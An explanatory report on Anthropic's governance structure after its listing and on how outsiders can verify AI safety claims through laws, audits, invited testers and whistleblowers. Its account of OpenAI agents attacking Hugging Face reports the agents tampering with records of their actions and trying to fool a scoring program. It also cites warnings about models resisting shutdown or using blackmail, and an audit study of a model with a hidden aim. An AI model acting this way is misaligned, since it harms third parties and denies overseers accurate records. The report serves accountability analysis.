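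The trust elected Jay Kreps, co-founder of a software company, to Anthropic's board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In early 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026) reported that the April appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority for the first time.

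Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Narasimhan has relevant experience, having run a business that must test its products for harm before selling them. But both members are directors of the company whose decisions they examine, whereas OpenAI's safety committee belongs to its nonprofit.

### Electing the board

In September 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, one of them vacant. The new structure raises the founders' seats from two to three, so a full board would have four directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote in the shareholder election, so the public can't elect any director against the founders' wishes.

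Public shareholders have less power at Anthropic than at some other companies with powerful insiders. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects most of its board through a special class of shares, but public shareholders alone elect about 30% of the directors. Anthropic's public shareholders affect the result only if the founders can't agree.

The trust's majority may also be less secure than it appears. thezvi notes that one of the trust's seats has more complicated rules than the others. Without that seat, the trust would hold only three of the board's seven seats.

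Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect a majority of the board. That status exempts it from some requirements, such as having only independent directors on the committee that nominates board members. The Standard reported that Anthropic uses the exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. She can therefore help select people who will supervise her and her brother, although the trust has the final say on the directors it elects.

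### Removing the chief executive

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Only the board can appoint or remove the chief executive. If all four directors elected by the trust wanted him to go, they could outvote the other three. If they refused to remove him, the trustees could replace them with people who would. Founder LLC's votes wouldn't help him, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's directors.

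If one of the four seats were empty, a three-to-three vote would leave Amodei in his job. Even if he were dismissed, the founders could keep him on the board, because the trust can remove only the directors it elects. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC if he still met the conditions for membership.

When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. One difference was that Anthropic's directors had to consider shareholders' interests, while OpenAI's had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. But at the time, the trust didn't yet elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Now it does, and the directors it elects have much the same legal power to dismiss the chief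 executive as OpenAI's board had in 2023.

They would also face much the same practical problem. The other founders include the heads of Anthropic's computing, scientific and interpretability work. If they left with Amodei and many researchers followed, the directors would have to rebuild the company or invite him back. As at OpenAI, staff would be more likely to accept his dismissal if the directors showed them clear evidence of danger.

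### Changing or abolishing the trust

In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, in case the experiment went wrong. Critics replied that outsiders couldn't judge this safeguard without knowing the percentages required, and that a few large investors might together hold enough shares to meet them.

Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation allowed the trust to be changed either by holders of 85% of the voting power or by holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares if other groups also approved, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026). Longterm Wiki reports that the 85% threshold was previously 75%, so changing the trust without the founders became harder.

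Those percentages predate the Class E and Class F shares, so they don't show who can change the trust today. According to Libnanews, the current rules set separate conditions for amending the Class T share. Mowshowitz concludes in thezvi that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which would make it independent of investors but not of the people it is supposed to supervise.

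Some evidence fits Mowshowitz's reading. Class E shares vote only on limited matters, and Business Standard reported that Anthropic planned to use employees' votes to break ties on some issues. His claim also implies that the founders need employees' help to overrule the trust. Since the founders hold about 61% of the general vote, they would need that help only if the rule he has in mind requires more than an ordinary majority or separate approval by employees. His claim remains one reader's interpretation until it can be checked against the exact threshold. "Overruling" the trust could also mean less than abolishing it, such as deciding who fills one disputed seat.

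Delaware law gives the trust some protection by default. The board normally has to propose a change to the certificate before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. A class of shares also normally has a separate vote on any change that would harm its special rights. The founders and employees would therefore need the trust's cooperation to change the certificate, unless the certificate provides another way to do so. Anthropic said in 2023 that shareholders could act without the trustees' consent, which suggests that its rules included one.

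The speed of the procedure for suspending the trust's powers could matter as much as the percentage. Suppose the trustees wanted to replace two directors who had approved a dangerous release. If the founders and employees could suspend the trust's powers within a week, the trustees would know that they might lose their authority by using it. If the process took six months and needed the board's support, the trustees could replace the directors first.

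Employees would be a weak check on the founders in such a dispute. The founders hire and promote them, and most employees would probably know the founders much better than they know the trustees. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported Altman against the board in 2023. Still, requiring employees' approval is better than not requiring it, since many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated concern for safety and could refuse to help the founders remove a safeguard.

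### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has no fixed end date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period starts, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it, Libnanews reports. The founders' control would therefore last about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three. The Class E shares end when the Class F share does.

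Class A shareholders would then decide general questions and elect a minority of the directors, while the trust would keep its right to elect the majority. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Companies used to adopt this system to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer needed at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

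The trust would therefore matter much more without the founders. While they remain, they can use their votes to support the trust against investors or to oppose it. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control past the point when Anthropic thinks AI will far exceed human abilities. On that timetable, they would still be in charge of the most important decisions.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Those rules alone would offer little protection, because Delaware law gives directors so much freedom in weighing profit against the public benefit.

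### What each group gains from growth

The founders would gain a great deal from growth, even after their charitable pledges. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a founder's 240 million shares would be worth about $21 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion. Anthropic gave about 5% of its shares, or 846.8 million, to its Public Benefit Fund, and that stake would be worth about $75 billion at the same valuation.

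If a long delay cut the share price by 30%, a founder would lose about $1.3 billion of the money they meant to keep, and the causes they support would lose about $5 billion. The pledge reduces a founder's personal reason to oppose the delay, since having $3 billion instead of $4 billion would change little in their life. But it also gives them a charitable reason to favour growth, similar to the one OpenAI's Foundation has.

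The founders can give shares away without losing control. Lichtenberg notes that each could give up 98% of their shares and still help direct the 50.1%. Dario Amodei also has the right to vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. The founders each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, or 1.4% of what they held, so they remain heavily exposed to the share price.

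Employees also own shares and options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises and can become worthless if the price falls far enough. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, held nearly 9.5 million shares including options, worth more than $800 million at the same valuation before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who stand to gain less personally from a rise in the company's value, though their chosen charities still benefit.

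The Public Benefit Fund has a similar interest but no general vote. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has given control and charitable money to separate bodies, so a trustee who supports a delay doesn't reduce the trust's own budget for good causes.

The trustees receive no shares. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which gives them a reason to keep their positions but no reward for raising the share price. The directors they elect can still have a stake in the company's growth. Hastings had 9,410 shares, worth less than $1 million at that valuation, and a donor-advised fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering. Liddell considered buying $3 million worth, Financial Express reported. These sums may be small compared with their other wealth.

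In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that independent directors don't necessarily act in society's interest, and that even inventive corporate structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. Even a trustee with no shares could favour fast growth to stay ahead of careless rivals.

### The case for insulating Anthropic from shareholders

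An ordinary company's shareholders can replace directors who give up too much profit. If Anthropic were such a company and lost several billion dollars by delaying a model for six months, a hedge fund could buy shares, promise to release the model immediately and persuade other investors to support its candidates for the board. Founder control makes that campaign pointless and helps Anthropic resist a takeover by a buyer that cares less about safety. Anthropic says its structure could make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

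Anthropic told investors about this arrangement before they bought shares. The Straits Times quotes the company's warning that decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who disliked the arrangement could have invested elsewhere, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic deceived them.

Founder control is also common and doesn't usually seem to hurt investors. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to data from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the better results, because the founders of the most promising companies may be in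 the best position to demand it. The figures also measure only returns to investors, whereas Anthropic's structure is meant to protect people who own no shares.

Anthropic spreads power among its founders more widely than many similar companies do. Mark Zuckerberg alone controls Meta's votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX's. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders have to agree, so one founder's bad judgement can't decide a vote. But the seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they may be more likely to share a mistake than people who had reached their views separately.

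### The case against it

Shareholders sometimes want more safety than management does. The Straits Times reported that Meta for years resisted investors who tried to raise concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Mark Zuckerberg's control let the company ignore these investors, when listening to them might have saved money and protected children. Anthropic's structure would block a shareholder campaign for caution as easily as one for faster releases.

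Large pension and index funds might have a good reason to campaign for Anthropic to be more cautious. They own shares in thousands of companies, so an AI accident that damaged the whole economy could cost them far more than they would gain from Anthropic's growth. Such a campaign couldn't succeed under this structure, but that may not matter much in practice because these funds have often been reluctant to challenge successful managers.

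The founders also judge their own conduct. They set strategy as executives, hold three board seats, and can defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal that criticises the result. In September, The Straits Times reported Anthropic's explanation that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the safety case then depends partly on their character. The public also has no vote on whether they are suited to the role, although a catastrophe would affect everyone.

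The trust is the main reply to this objection, but it is largely untested. There is no public record of it overruling management. Before February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework required the board to consult the trust about changes. The company then dropped its pledge to pause, and no trustee is known to have objected in public. The trustees may have agreed with the change, won improvements to it in private, or lacked the will to oppose it. Outsiders can't tell which, because the trust doesn't regularly report what it has asked for or refused.

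*Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, a 2025 forum post, draws the harsher conclusion. Anthropic's defenders can reply that its governance has changed since then, because the trust's directors now form a majority of the board and the company has to publish much more about itself. But the founders also gained 50.1% of the vote in the same period, so although the trust gained power relative to them on the board, it lost power on matters that shareholders decide.

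A trust that has never overruled anyone could still influence decisions. Managers may abandon a reckless plan because they expect the directors to reject it, but this would leave no record to distinguish it from a trust with no influence. Better evidence would be a case in which management wanted to release a profitable model, the trust or its directors objected, and the company waited.

### The market pressures that remain

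Shareholders can't dismiss management under founder control, but they can still sell their shares. Anthropic pays staff partly in shares, so a sharp fall in the share price would make its job offers less attractive unless it issued more shares or paid more cash. The company would also raise less money from any later sale of shares, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more capital for its computing commitments.

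The rules on when insiders may sell could make short-term results matter more. Most existing holders have to wait 180 days after the offering, but the company allows some earlier sales, and several of the larger ones are tied to its earnings reports. The founders can sell some of their shares after the first-quarter results, according to Legal 500. Staff who plan to sell after a report have a reason to want good news in it, and a model delay could be bad news.

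Shareholders can also sue if they believe Anthropic misled them, however few votes they hold. This gives the company a reason to describe known dangers accurately in its public statements. It may also make lawyers more cautious about what staff write on uncertain dangers.

Lenders are in a stronger position than public shareholders, because Anthropic has to repay its debts or renegotiate them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. Broadcom agreed to finance $42 billion of chip costs through notes at 9% interest. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If it had borrowed the full amount, it would owe about $3.8 billion more after a year in which it delayed its products.

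Google can reward growth even more directly because, according to Rijo, it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the trust's directors delayed a model and Anthropic missed such a target, Google could withhold money without needing a vote.

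## How can outsiders check safety claims that rest on secret methods?

Outsiders can often test how a model behaves without learning how its developer built it. They need access to the model and, to check for some dangers, to the developer's records, but the developer mostly sets the terms of that access. The developer knows more than anyone else about how safe its model is, earns more if people believe it is safe, and can cite trade secrets when outsiders ask for proof.

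### What makes a safety claim credible

A safety claim is more credible if making it falsely would be expensive. Suppose a developer offers $100 million to anyone who gets past its filter against biological weapons within a month. The offer costs the developer $5 million on average if the filter is good and has a 5% chance of failing, but $60 million if the filter is weak and has a 60% chance. If a reputation for good filters is worth $20 million, only a developer with a good filter gains by making the offer. The offer is therefore evidence that the filter is good, even for customers who can't see how it works.

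This works for failures that someone can demonstrate soon, but works badly for a model that would misbehave only in rare circumstances or a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for.

A safety claim is more credible if someone independent can test it. If a tester sends 3,000 varied requests to a safety filter and it stops them all, the tester can be about 95% confident that no more than one in 1,000 similar requests would get through. A service that received a million such requests could still let through up to 1,000. The test also doesn't cover kinds of requests the tester never tried, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

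Outsiders need deeper access to a model to detect some dangers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that the material developers guard most closely is also among the most useful for finding hidden flaws.

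### What the law makes companies reveal

Three American states and the European Union require frontier developers to reveal some safety information but let them keep trade secrets from the public.

| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | What a developer may withhold from the public | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of risk tests for each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | What is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets" | None required |
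| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | Redactions "necessary" to protect trade secrets | None required |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summary of training data; in some cases, summaries of the framework and risk reports | Fuller reports, and documents that officials request | "Sensitive commercial information" | External evaluators, with exceptions; officials can test models |
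| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Framework; risk summaries; redacted audit report | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Redacted passages, including trade secrets | Yearly audit from 2028 |

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a passage to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction and keep the full text for five years (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The developer doesn't have to send the full text to anyone, so the attorney general would normally see it only after starting an investigation. Because SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions, the state could challenge a company that hides an embarrassing test result as a trade secret, but officials would first have to suspect it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

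SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers claims about secret methods as well as published ones. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public can't obtain these documents under California's public records law, but it will get a yearly summary from 2027, without company names or trade secrets.

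The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the attack caused no known injuries or billion-dollar damage. It would probably count only if the agents had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls or monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did tamper with records of their actions, but apparently to fool a scoring program rather than OpenAI's staff, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the attack.

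New York replaced much of the text of its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says developers must describe and justify their redactions "where possible". Large developers will send summaries of internal risks to New York's financial regulator, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. The law firm Akerman says neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

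The European Commission has stronger powers. It can request documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It has to protect "confidential business information or trade secrets", so a developer can't use secrecy as a reason to refuse, but the public may never see what the Commission learns. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $140 million. Many of the detailed safety commitments are in the voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed but Meta refused to sign.

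### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, an auditor will check each year whether a large developer has met its duties under the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to meet them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

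CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that, before the bill passed, the state's Senate Republican leader complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators responded by adding required qualifications for auditors. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This is a fair worry, because AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceptive, whereas accountants have had decades to agree on how to count revenue.

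An audit also mainly tests whether a company kept its promises. If Anthropic's current framework has no general duty to pause, an auditor can't fault the company for failing to pause. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with strict rules that it sometimes broke.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law bars them from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient to keep a client. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report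 falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Illinois could adopt the same arrangement without revealing any developer's secrets.

Congress could change these rules before the first audit. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers. One of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

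### Outside testers whom the companies invite

Until audits begin, most outside checks in the United States depend on the companies' consent.

| | UK AI Security Institute | METR | Embedded evaluators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Some models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Depends on each agreement | Similar to an employee's, as proposed | Unclear |
| Independence | Government body without power to demand access | Nonprofit that needs developers' cooperation | Outside experts working inside the company | External auditor |
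| Who pays | British taxpayers | Donors; developers give free use of models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Right to publish | Publishes some findings | Depends on each agreement | Unclear | Unclear |
| Status | Testing since 2024 | Testing and reviewing | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 | Signed in September 2026 |

The UK institute has the best combination of expertise and financial independence. But the British government wants AI companies to invest in the country, and a developer that disliked the institute's findings could refuse to share its next model.

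Evaluators embedded in a company could see things that outside testers miss, such as a manager shortening a test to meet a release date. They could also come to identify with the company's staff, as regulators stationed in banks sometimes have. Their value will depend on whether they can report a problem publicly or to a regulator without the company's permission.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would risk bad publicity but no legal penalty under it.

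### The reports on the Hugging Face breach

In August 2026, OpenAI and an outside team each reported on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's report was 37 pages and the outside team's was 91, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside team, made up of two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the team's access and its limits in detail.

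| Subject | What the investigators had | What OpenAI alone controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages | About 1.2 million entries from the main message board | The servers that held them |
| The agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts, with the models' written reasoning | The full set of transcripts |
| The main model | Transcripts of its work | The model itself and the details of its training |
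| OpenAI's response | Conversations with nine researchers | Its internal investigation and repairs, which were out of scope |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the general terms of their access | The right to remove any other non-public information |

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with the team. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The team couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

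To check whether OpenAI had given it most of the relevant records, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it could see a bit over 90% of the activity. The check would have shown if OpenAI had left out the transcripts of many active agents, but not if it had deleted messages before copying the board.

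The investigation also changed the public account of the attack. Many reports had described the agents as stealing the answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. They were trying to keep it from detecting how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI had not included that check.

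The team took no fee but received about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It relied heavily on one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The team found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took the agents' side uncritically, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

OpenAI used its right to redact partly to protect intellectual property. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Such a statement lets outsiders warn readers about a harmful redaction without revealing what was removed. The missing training details matter more for preventing another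 attack, because they might help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that OpenAI's editorial control meant the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". Another, responding to complaints about the narrow scope, pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its initial access proved insufficient. The team admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The analysis seems to have been reasonably independent, although the team did not independently choose what to investigate.

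Hugging Face supplied evidence that OpenAI did not control. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is nearly all text and omits the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI's transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the attackers on 13 July. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had no independent record to compare with OpenAI's account.

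OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such access would let them answer questions this investigation could not, but it would expose much more of a developer's proprietary techniques.

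### Employees as a check

Employees can reveal problems that a company would never show to invited testers, but OpenAI once gave its staff strong financial reasons to stay silent. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

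Sam Altman apologised for OpenAI's threat to take back earned shares from departing employees who wouldn't promise not to criticise the company. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the condition and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had restricted criticism, and told former staff that they could raise safety concerns anyway.

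SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

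But this protection covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the statute's text on GovBuddy. An engineer who notices a danger while working on a product may fall outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of law, but perhaps not for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Illinois will also prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports that a developer has violated the state's new law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

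Confidentiality agreements still strongly deter employees from speaking out, because explaining why a model is dangerous may require describing a secret training method. An employee who goes to the press could be sued even if the disclosure would benefit the public. Employees may also know only part of a problem, because companies limit what each person can see.

Owning shares gives employees another reason to stay silent. If an employee owns $5 million worth and a public warning would cut the price by 10%, they would lose $500,000 by speaking out. Anthropic's staff can more easily remove this incentive because the company is listed, so they can sell their shares on the stock market once the restrictions on sales end. OpenAI is unlisted, so its staff mostly depend on the company to arrange sales.

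### What securities law adds

Anthropic now has legal duties to its investors that OpenAI doesn't yet have. If its prospectus contained a materially false statement about safety, people who bought shares in the offering could sue without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. If they had bought $50 billion worth of shares and the price fell 20% when the truth came out, they could claim up to about $10 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. For statements made after the offering, investors normally have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly.

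A listed company also has to publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events within four business days, including a cybersecurity incident that it considers material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, whether or not it matters to public safety. A worrying test result from an unreleased model, for example, might matter a lot to biosecurity officials without affecting the company's value.

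Companies may also stay silent about some material facts. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence violates the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something the company said misleading. Companies can also black out details in the contracts they file if those details aren't material and the company normally treats them as confidential. A vague claim such as "safety is our priority" is hard to challenge because courts often treat it as ordinary promotion.

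Broad risk factors give outsiders little to test. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns that models could "resist shutdown" or use "blackmail", and that a self-improving model could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". These warnings help investors understand what might go wrong, but they don't show how often a given Claude model failed a specific test.

Warning investors about a risk doesn't always protect a company from lawsuits. Facebook told investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data, even though the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue because Facebook had described a past event as only a possibility. Anthropic might face a similar claim if it knew that one of its models had already caused a serious breach and warned only that this could happen.

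Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a company to support its business claims before a listing, as the National Law Review explains. They review disclosures but do not test models. The Commission normally publishes its letters and the company's replies at least 20 business days after the review ends, so outsiders may learn whether the staff asked Anthropic for evidence about safety.

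### Checking a method without publishing it

Confidential access lets an expert inspect a secret method and publish only the conclusion. The expert could work on the developer's computers, study the weights and training data, and leave without a copy. The developer could identify the tested model by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if any weight changes. An inspector with access to the developer's servers could later confirm that customers were using the same model. Readers would still have to trust the expert's skill and honesty, and the hash would not show changes to filters outside the model.

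Staged disclosure suits methods that lose their commercial value within months. A developer could give its training recipe to a regulator when it releases a model and publish the recipe a year later. If it also published a hash of the document at release, anyone could later check that it hadn't rewritten the recipe after an accident. The hash would not prove that the recipe was true or complete, and the public could not examine the recipe during the first year, when the model was most widely used.

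Developers can also share safety techniques with each other while keeping the rest of their methods secret. If three rivals try a new technique for reducing deception and it works on all their models, the inventor's claim about the technique becomes much stronger. But their results would not show that the inventor used it properly on its own model.

Rivals can test a company's models directly. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. A rival has the skill to find flaws and a commercial reason to report them, although two companies that test each other might also agree to be lenient. Neither company gave the other its model weights, so neither could examine how the other's models worked internally.

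Outsiders have the most difficulty checking whether a developer has shown them everything relevant. Wijk and colleagues could compare messages with transcripts, and Hugging Face had its own logs. But if a failed test left no trace outside the company, outsiders may have to rely on an employee to tell them about it.
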